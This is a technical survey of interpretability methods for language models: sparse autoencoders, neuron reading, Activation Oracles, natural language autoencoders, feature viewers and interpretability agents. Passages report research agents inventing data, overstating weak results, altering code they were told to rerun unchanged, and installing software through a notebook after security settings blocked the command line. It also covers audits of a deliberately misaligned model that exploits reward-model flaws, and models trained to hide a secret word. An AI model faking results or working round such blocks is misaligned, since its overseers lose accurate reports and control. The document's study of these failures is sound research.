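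‖MLP(x) − (W_d f + b_d)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder approximates the computation an MLP performs. Developers can therefore use a transcoder to trace how features at one layer produce features at the next. A transcoder can mislead them if it produces the right output in a different way from the MLP.

Few developers need to train SAEs or transcoders from scratch. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which has both for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. But a downloaded SAE may miss whatever a developer's fine-tuning has added to the model.

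#### The case against them

In March 2025 the group behind the first Gemma Scope published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both the familiar and the new kinds. A probe restricted to one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

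Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers 113 datasets. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement, even with few examples or noisy labels.

Another criticism is that the features may not reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They scored the features with a standard automated test, in which a language model describes each feature and then predicts when it will activate. The scores were similar to those for features from trained models. A random network still passes on information about its input tokens, so an SAE can find a feature in it that activates on the token *France*. A high score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, but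 not that the model learned it during training.

Defenders of SAEs reply that the probe comparisons use the wrong task. A developer who can already label harmful prompts doesn't need a method for discovering unlabelled features. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this case in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random network as a comparison and measuring how abstract features are, rather than abandoning SAEs.

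SAEs also have a mixed record at discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned from invented documents about flaws in the reward models used in training, and it exploited those flaws. An SAE trained on general data didn't reliably improve the agents' success rate. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier audit by another Anthropic team, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents. Together, the audits support the defenders' claim that SAEs can reveal something nobody has labelled, but only if the SAE's training data contains enough of it.

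### Reading neurons directly

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In the best-known SAE study of 2023, Anthropic scored neurons in a small model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them, and the median score was 0. Several research groups argued in 2026 that people had given up on neurons too early.

In most recent models a neuron has two sets of input weights, *g* and *u*, and one fixed output vector *w*. For an MLP input *x*,

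a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds *aw* to the residual stream. Like the function in GPT-2's MLPs, SiLU lets large positive values through and blocks strongly negative ones, so *g* works as a gate. If g·x = 3 and u·x = −2, then a ≈ −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7*w*. A neuron can therefore push the stream in two opposite directions, and researchers describe each sign, or pole, separately.

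To read a neuron, a developer collects the texts on which each pole is strongest, applies a lens to *w* or −*w* to see which words it promotes, and writes a short description. This needs no second network to stand in for the model, but it requires many descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, each with two poles, for a total of about 917,000 poles.

#### What the 2026 studies measured

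In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. This challenged one of the main reasons for training an SAE.

Cammarata went further in October and estimated, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In this account, most apparent mixtures are a single job that broadened during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence for superposition, with ordinary improvements to its design but the same size and data. The share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to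 99–100%.

Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on judgements about how many of a neuron's weaker activations to count and what counts as "one thing".

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, used tests that depend less on such choices. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero for each token, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways:

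- **Detection.** Given the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. This is a lenient comparison, since knowing the general topic would often be enough.
- **Simulation.** Activations predicted from the description made up for 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
- **Writing.** From the description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

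Earlier researchers mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic used the J-lens to study what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also on references to the writer of the Gospel of John. It adds "John" in both cases, though the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The J-lens expresses everything in tokens, so this test could miss a concept that has no word of its own.

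#### How far this goes against superposition

In the standard view of messy neurons, a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features together wherever they interfere least, so the combination a developer finds on a neuron is close to arbitrary. Cammarata instead expects the meanings to be related, and expects a smaller network to learn broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars, rather than pack unrelated ones together.

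The results favour Cammarata on how most strongly active neurons behave, but they don't refute superposition, which is a claim about how many features a layer holds. A layer could still hold more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern across many readable neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread out in this way. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

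The sparsity result looks less impressive across a wider range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons the model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because larger models have many more neurons. A developer who wants a full account of one prediction therefore has more to read in a larger model, even if every neuron has a clear description.

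According to the same study, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that runs on every token. Counting it raises the share of neurons their model kept from about 8% to about 18%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the result holds for those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some of it probably does.

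In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than probes trained on labelled examples. Neurons chosen this way are therefore a reasonable first detector for a developer who has no labels yet.

### Models that describe activations in words

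Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking whole models down into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that the team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading its output reveals less. People investigating a strange incident often don't know what to look for, so it's hard for them to train a probe or search a list of a million features. A description in ordinary language would be more convenient if they could trust it.

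#### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model that further training has taught to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each captured activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the captured vector *v* to the oracle's own hidden state *h* at that question mark:

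h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The software rescales the added vector *v* to the same length as *h*. If *h* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* = (0, 10), the software shrinks *v* to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). Activations from different layers can have very different lengths, and rescaling puts them on the same scale.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the tokens before or after the captured ones. Training took 10 H100 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B.

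In one test, the researchers used the oracle on 20 models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier inspection tool, which used the logit lens. In another test, models had learned invented biographies, and the oracle received only activations from a sentence giving the person's name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% without the training. The researchers had no probe for comparison because many answers occurred only three to five times in the data.

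An oracle nearly always answers, whether or not the activation contains the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the publicly released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently fabricated details when asked for specifics. Some apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that, so a developer who already has the text learns nothing new.

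Some of the poor results came from the scoring. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a sycophantic example than for an ordinary one 83% of the time.

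They also filtered out guesses by asking the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. In the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases got an answer. Oracles trained further on specific tasks still didn't beat simple linear probes, so a probe remains the better choice for a well-defined property with labelled examples.

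#### Natural Language Autoencoders

The wording of a question can suggest an answer to an oracle. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) take no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a short text *z* about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

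average ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbaliser writes several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce texts like those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activation from the text through ordinary supervised training.

This formula does not require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. Reconstruction typically begins at an FVE of 0.3–0.4 and reaches 0.6–0.8.

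NLAs require the most compute of the five methods. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts and read selected parts instead.

In the audit where the SAE didn't help, agents with an NLA could find the hidden motive without access to the model's training data. But while descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint included the reward-model flaws, those from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't. A description that leaves something out is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about it.

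#### How much do the descriptions invent?

For one text about Korean history, an NLA named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. To measure such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

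Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. A judge model splits each description into single claims and labels each one as supported by the text, contradicted by it or unsupported. It must quote evidence for the first two labels. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported, and those claims took up more than half of the tokens.

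One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it included three names that were all wrong. Getting the general content right helps explain how such unreliable descriptions can still be useful. Another model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

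The judge compares claims with the text, so it could count a correct statement about what the model was about to write as unsupported. The 76–93% range is therefore not the rate of false statements about the model's internal state. But a developer reading an NLA can't check most statements of that kind, and the ones they can check give little reason for confidence.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, invented content and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. This differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude, perhaps because the models and judges were different.

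Better reconstruction doesn't remove the invented claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is because the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, and a false sentence can supply it. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "mentions a Joseon king" for every text about Korean history. The reconstructor would learn to associate the phrase with Korean history and recover the activation well, even when the text mentioned no king. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately instead of treating good reconstruction as evidence that the whole description is right.

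Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But the remaining two average to zero, so the best guess of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise, which "horizontal" helps it do. Across the three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented content, though it can still reward unsupported wording.

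A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. Accuracy improved substantially, and most of their other tests showed no meaningful loss. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, since vague descriptions contain few false claims. Without the judge, training beyond the first 100 rounds made the descriptions less likely to mention a plausible method behind a maths answer or to indicate when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving.

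## Viewing and searching what was captured

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) initially has only a number to identify it. If feature 41424 fires on a prompt, the developer still has to find out what else makes it fire, and the SAE may have 131,072 features. Software therefore builds a page about each feature, and a language model labels the feature.

### Building a feature page

Neuronpedia, an open-source website, hosts such pages for many open models. Making one takes five steps:

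1. Run a large sample of text through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature fires and how strongly.
2. Sort each feature's activations by strength. The page shows the passages with the strongest ones and a histogram of all the strengths.
3. Multiply the feature's output direction by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with a hidden state. The highest and lowest scores show which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses.
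4. Give some of the passages to a language model, with the firing tokens marked, and have it write a short label.
5. Give a language model the label and some new passages, and have it predict where the feature fires. The better its predictions, the higher the label's score.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through the models they studied. To label each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens. They estimate that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

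The choice of text affects which features have any examples on their pages. In a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features never fired on web text split into 256-token pieces. With 1,024-token pieces, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1% even for short pieces. An empty page may therefore mean that the sample lacked text that activates the feature, not that the feature is dead.

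Labels can also miss a feature's effect on the output. One Neuronpedia page has the label "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", which GPT-4o mini wrote from tokens and their activations. The label may be right about where the feature fires, but it doesn't cover the tokens the feature promotes most, which include "typical", "example" and "sample", along with the Chinese and Turkish words for "example".

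*From Input to Output* (2026) distinguishes labels based on the text that activates a feature from labels based on the feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found that many features that are hard to label from the activating text can be labelled from their effect on the output. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, described in *np_max-act-logits*, uses both kinds of evidence. It shows the labelling model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten tokens the feature promotes most.

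### Why the strongest examples mislead

A page that shows only the strongest examples can make a feature look more specific than it is. One feature in Paulo and colleagues' paper fires on "will return", "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression". If all the strongest examples contained "return", the obvious label would be "the word *return*", which would fit every example on the page but miss most of the other places where the feature fires.

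The examples can also share something that the reader doesn't notice. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that fired at a strength of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It also fired at 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters c-a-t. A text sample in which those letters appeared only in words about cats would have hidden this.

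Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly with labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths. Labels from the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out passages where the feature doesn't fire, but they missed many of its weaker activations. Labels from the whole range covered more of that range and scored higher on average, though some were too broad to be useful.

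Testing a label only on the strongest examples would hide the difference. The researchers therefore scored each label on 100 passages where the feature fires, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 where it doesn't.

### How reliable the scores are

There are several ways to score a label. Paulo and colleagues estimated what each would cost with Llama 70B or, for embedding, a small text-encoding model. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 labels:

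| Test | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides whether the feature fires in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that fire | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the label and passage are | $50 | 0.32 |

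Fuzzing looks like the best choice here, since it agrees most with people and costs much less than simulation. But van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found it unreliable. They scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

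A reliability near 1 means that the same features score well each time, and one near 0 means that the ranking is mostly chance. When the researchers changed only the wording of the labels, reliability on the two models they tested was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. The two groups used different models and text samples, which may explain why they disagree about fuzzing.

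No test scored features consistently when van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random set of examples from the same text. The highest reliability was 0.35, and simulation's was about zero. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. Average scores changed much less, so the problem isn't visible in papers that report only averages. Each text collection in this study had only 320,000 tokens, and a larger sample might give steadier results. Still, a developer who uses scores to choose individual features should repeat the scoring with a second draw.

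### Choosing a viewer

Feature pages are one of four main kinds of viewer:

| Question | Viewer | What the developer starts with |
|---|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? | Feature browser | A feature number, a search term or a text |
| What does this attention head look at? | Attention-head viewer | A head |
| Which features led to this output? | Attribution graph | A prompt and an output token |
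| What was active during this conversation? | Conversation inspector | A chat transcript |

#### Feature browsers

Neuronpedia lets developers search 50 million features and other directions, either by finding labels similar in meaning to a phrase or by entering a text to see which features fire most strongly on it. Searching by text is safer when the labels are poor, and it also suits a developer who has no theory about why a prompt went wrong. The site also lets users test a feature on their own text because, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, a feature's top examples can be misleading.

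These pages describe public models. A developer who has fine-tuned one of these models can't assume the old labels are still accurate, and may need to repeat the five steps. Paulo and colleagues released their code for these steps as a library called delphi.

#### Attribution graphs

A feature page covers one feature across many texts, whereas an attribution graph covers many features on one prompt. Anthropic introduced these graphs in its circuit-tracing work of March 2025. The method replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders and keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is then a simple product:

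contribution = strength of the earlier feature × overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads

If a "France" feature has strength 2 and the overlap is 0.5, it adds 1 to the later feature's input. The software calculates this contribution for every pair, removes the weak links and draws the rest as a diagram, with the prompt at the bottom and the output token at the top. The diagram also has unlabeled nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

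Because the method fixed the attention weights, the first graphs could show that information moved from "France" to "speak" but not why a head looked at "France". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing explanation. A head's score for two tokens is the dot product of a query and a key. If the stream at the first token is a sum of features with strengths fₐ and directions dₐ, and the stream at the second has strengths g_b and directions d_b, then

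query · key = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (W_Q dₐ) · (W_K d_b)

Here W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The formula leaves out rescaling, constants and reconstruction errors. Each term corresponds to one pair of features, so the largest terms show which pairs made the head attend.

#### Conversation inspectors

Monitor, which the non-profit lab Transluce released in 2024, lets a developer chat with Llama 3.1 8B and select part of the conversation. It then lists the neurons that fired most strongly there, or those that most influenced a chosen piece of the reply. Each neuron comes with a description that a language model wrote in advance. A second language model groups related neurons and points out unexpected groups. This makes Monitor convenient for investigating a strange answer. But the descriptions are based on the examples that activate each neuron most strongly, so they can mislead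 in the same way as labels on feature pages.

### A case in HeadVis

Attention heads are harder to display than features because a head's behaviour depends on pairs of tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a viewer that Anthropic built for attention heads and reports its use on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. One of these heads was already known from a study of how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. In that task, the head attends from one line break to an earlier one and helps determine the line width.

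The researchers began with examples from a broad text collection instead of the line-breaking task. They found three behaviours:

- **Line breaks.** The head attends from a line break to a previous one, as in the earlier study.
- **Years.** The model's tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1".
- **Split words.** The tokeniser splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first.

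These three behaviours could still have been a single behaviour inside the head, since different tokens can produce similar activations. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They reduced each set to a few dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation don't necessarily affect the attention score.

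Next, they broke down the attention scores for years into pairs of features. The main pair was a feature that activates when the current token is "1" and a feature that activates when the current token is that year's last three digits. This fitted the idea that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999.

A final test put different years into a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the examples nor the feature pairs had revealed.

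Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The paper has only four case studies, so this conclusion also relies on earlier work. A head's different behaviours may still be related. Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples on broad data were of that kind. It seems to help the model repeat earlier content by finding whatever the model is about to mention. The researchers' best guess is that both are one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced. A developer who switches off a head to change one behaviour may damage others that the original test didn't cover.

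The tokens an attention head attends to aren't always enough to explain what it does. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto the "a", and the later head responds to places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08.

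*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia now hosts HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. A finder sorts heads by measures such as the induction score, which is high for heads that help the model continue a sequence it has already seen. Anthropic also released the viewer's code, which its *headvis* page describes as an unmaintained reference implementation. The release doesn't let users type in their own text, so a developer who wants to repeat the test with different years has to capture the attention weights with another tool.

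### Agents that run the inspection

Each step in the HeadVis case involved a guess, a small experiment and a decision about what to try next. AI agents can now do much of this work. NDIF provides instructions for using nnsight to coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but it doesn't report how reliably they use it.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, sells a more complete product called Silico, which it describes as an agent that "plans and runs experiments, returns results, and learns over time". According to Goodfire, Silico can detect when a model's predictions depend on spurious patterns, check the model's internal representations for problems and trace the causes of failures. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam says that a $1,000 monthly subscription covers five to ten experiments a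 week, or about $23 to $46 each. He also says that staff at a one-day internal hackathon removed half the parameters from some models without loss of performance.

These are the company's own accounts of its successes. Goodfire's product page gives no figures for how often Silico reaches a wrong conclusion.

Goodfire has been more open about the faults of Scribe, an earlier internal agent. *You and Your Research Agent* reports that agents tend to be too optimistic. Some invented data when a bug blocked the real experiment. Others described poor results as "meaningful signal", or accepted 100% accuracy that came from an error in their own code. When security settings blocked agents from installing software through the command line, they installed it through a notebook instead.

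#### What tests have found

Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on finding features. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings, the agent had to choose one of 131,072 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. It could write its own test texts and see which features fired, but it couldn't see the texts used for scoring. The final score is the average of three parts:

| Part | What it measures | Best agent | Expert's choice |
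|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | How prominent the feature is on texts with the concept, relative to the expert's choice | 75.35 | 100.00 |
| Activation | How well it separates these texts from similar and unrelated ones | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | How much adding the feature brings the concept into the model's output | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Overall | Average of the three | 65.82 | 85.56 |

Kimi K3 had the best overall score, but the best agent differed from row to row. The agents were nearly as good as the expert at finding features that fire on the right texts, but much worse at finding ones that change the output.

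The overall score may understate the quality of some of the models' choices. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's, scoring 88.8 on steering against 85.0. Its overall score was still only 64.2 because the feature fires weakly and so received a rank score of 4.

Other errors were clearly the agents' own. Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible Portuguese, Spanish and English versions of a sentence, then chose a feature that fired at 3.81 on the Portuguese and 4.50 on the English. On another task, GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that fired at 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report. In both cases the agent's own results contained the evidence against its choice, so a developer can catch such errors by asking for the raw values on the control texts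 as well as the conclusion. Testing more features didn't guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 tested 32 features per task on average and Claude Opus 5 tested 80, but their overall scores were almost equal.

Letting an agent design its own experiments doesn't always help. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain the roles of attention heads and MLPs in six published analyses. The agent ran about 14 tool calls per part, but its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those from a single pass over a fixed set of results. Results also varied considerably between runs.

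Matching a published explanation is a weak test. Without running any experiments, Claude could recite the published roles of individual heads in GPT-2 small for the well-known task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It didn't mention during the analysis that it recognised the task. It didn't rely on memory alone, because performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise. Published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. One head was labelled a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time.

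Agents may help more with labelling features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps several possible explanations of a feature, writes texts to distinguish between them, and revises the explanations that fail. The system's labels for Gemma 2 features were better than those written in one attempt.

Specialised tools have given mixed results. Barez and colleagues report that access to Activation Oracles did not clearly help agents. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an agent built for interpretability research. To test it, its developers had it check claims from 16 papers without seeing the papers. Human and AI judges rated its work about 9% to 13% higher than that of Claude Code, a general coding agent.

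Goodfire recommends having a second agent criticise the first one's work, and describes a case where GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tested agents as reviewers of interpretability research and found that they caught concrete problems human reviewers had missed. But when a result was hard to interpret, the reviewing agents could default to a neutral or positive verdict. They also sometimes altered code they were supposed to rerun exactly, so a developer should check that the code the agent ran matches the original.

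## Testing a reading by changing the activations

Like probes, labels and feature pages can show that an activation accompanies a behaviour, but not that it causes the behaviour. Suppose a "tourist attraction" feature fires whenever a model correctly names a landmark's city. The model may use that feature to find the city, or it may use other activations, and the feature fires only because a word like "Eiffel" triggers both. In the second case, deleting the feature would not change the answers.

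A convincing description of what a model's activations represent can still be wrong. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 test by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators read the sentences that scored highest along one coordinate of the model's embeddings and found a pattern in 80% of cases. They also found one in 82% of cases for random directions, but in only 14% for random sets of sentences.

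Three tests change the activation. Ablation removes it, patching replaces it with its value from another input, and steering adds a vector to it. The code for each is much like the hook that turned "truth" into "lie".

### Ablation

An ablation needs a replacement value, and there are three common choices. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on "The Eiffel Tower is in", 4.5 on "The Colosseum is in", and 5 on average over a large dataset.

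| Ablation | New value on the Eiffel Tower prompt | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the neuron contributes |
| Mean | 5 | Whatever sets this prompt apart from the average |
| Resampled | 4.5 | Whatever sets this prompt apart from the Colosseum prompt |

If the neuron's activation always stays near 5, the later layers have never received a 0 from it, so setting it to 0 may break the answer for reasons unrelated to the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider using the mean slightly more principled than using zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer resampling, which changes one thing and controls for the rest.

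To ablate SAE features, the developer subtracts their contributions from the hidden state, a method that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) writes as

h̃ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's strength and dᵢ its direction. If *h* is (3, 2) and the feature has strength 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8), the result is (1.8, 0.4). The rest of the model then runs from there.

Ablating features can have a large or small effect on a model's performance. In one test in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine chosen features cut accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines GPT-2 features that each activate for one name in the sentence-completion task about Mary and John. Ablating one feature weakened the model's preference for the corresponding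 name and left other prompts almost unaffected, but the model still got 98% of prompts right with fifteen such features ablated at once.

### Activation patching

Patching compares two runs that differ in one respect. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the model completes the "clean" prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the "corrupted" prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

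1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as an MLP's output at the last token, with the saved value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The two landmark names may split into different numbers of tokens, so the developer has to check that each saved value goes to the matching position. The last token, "in", is the easiest to match.

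The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the raw score (logit) for "Paris" minus the one for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. Then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean preference in full.

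#### What a recovery of 0.8 establishes

On this pair of prompts, patching the activation is enough to move the model's output most of the way from Rome to Paris. This shows that the activation has a causal effect here, but the result may not hold for other prompts.

Several activations can each have a recovery of 0.8, so that score doesn't mean that 80% of the knowledge is stored at one point. An activation late in the model already reflects the computation in every earlier layer. If the developer patches the last hidden state at the last token, recovery is exactly 1 on any pair of prompts, because the model computes its answer from that state alone.

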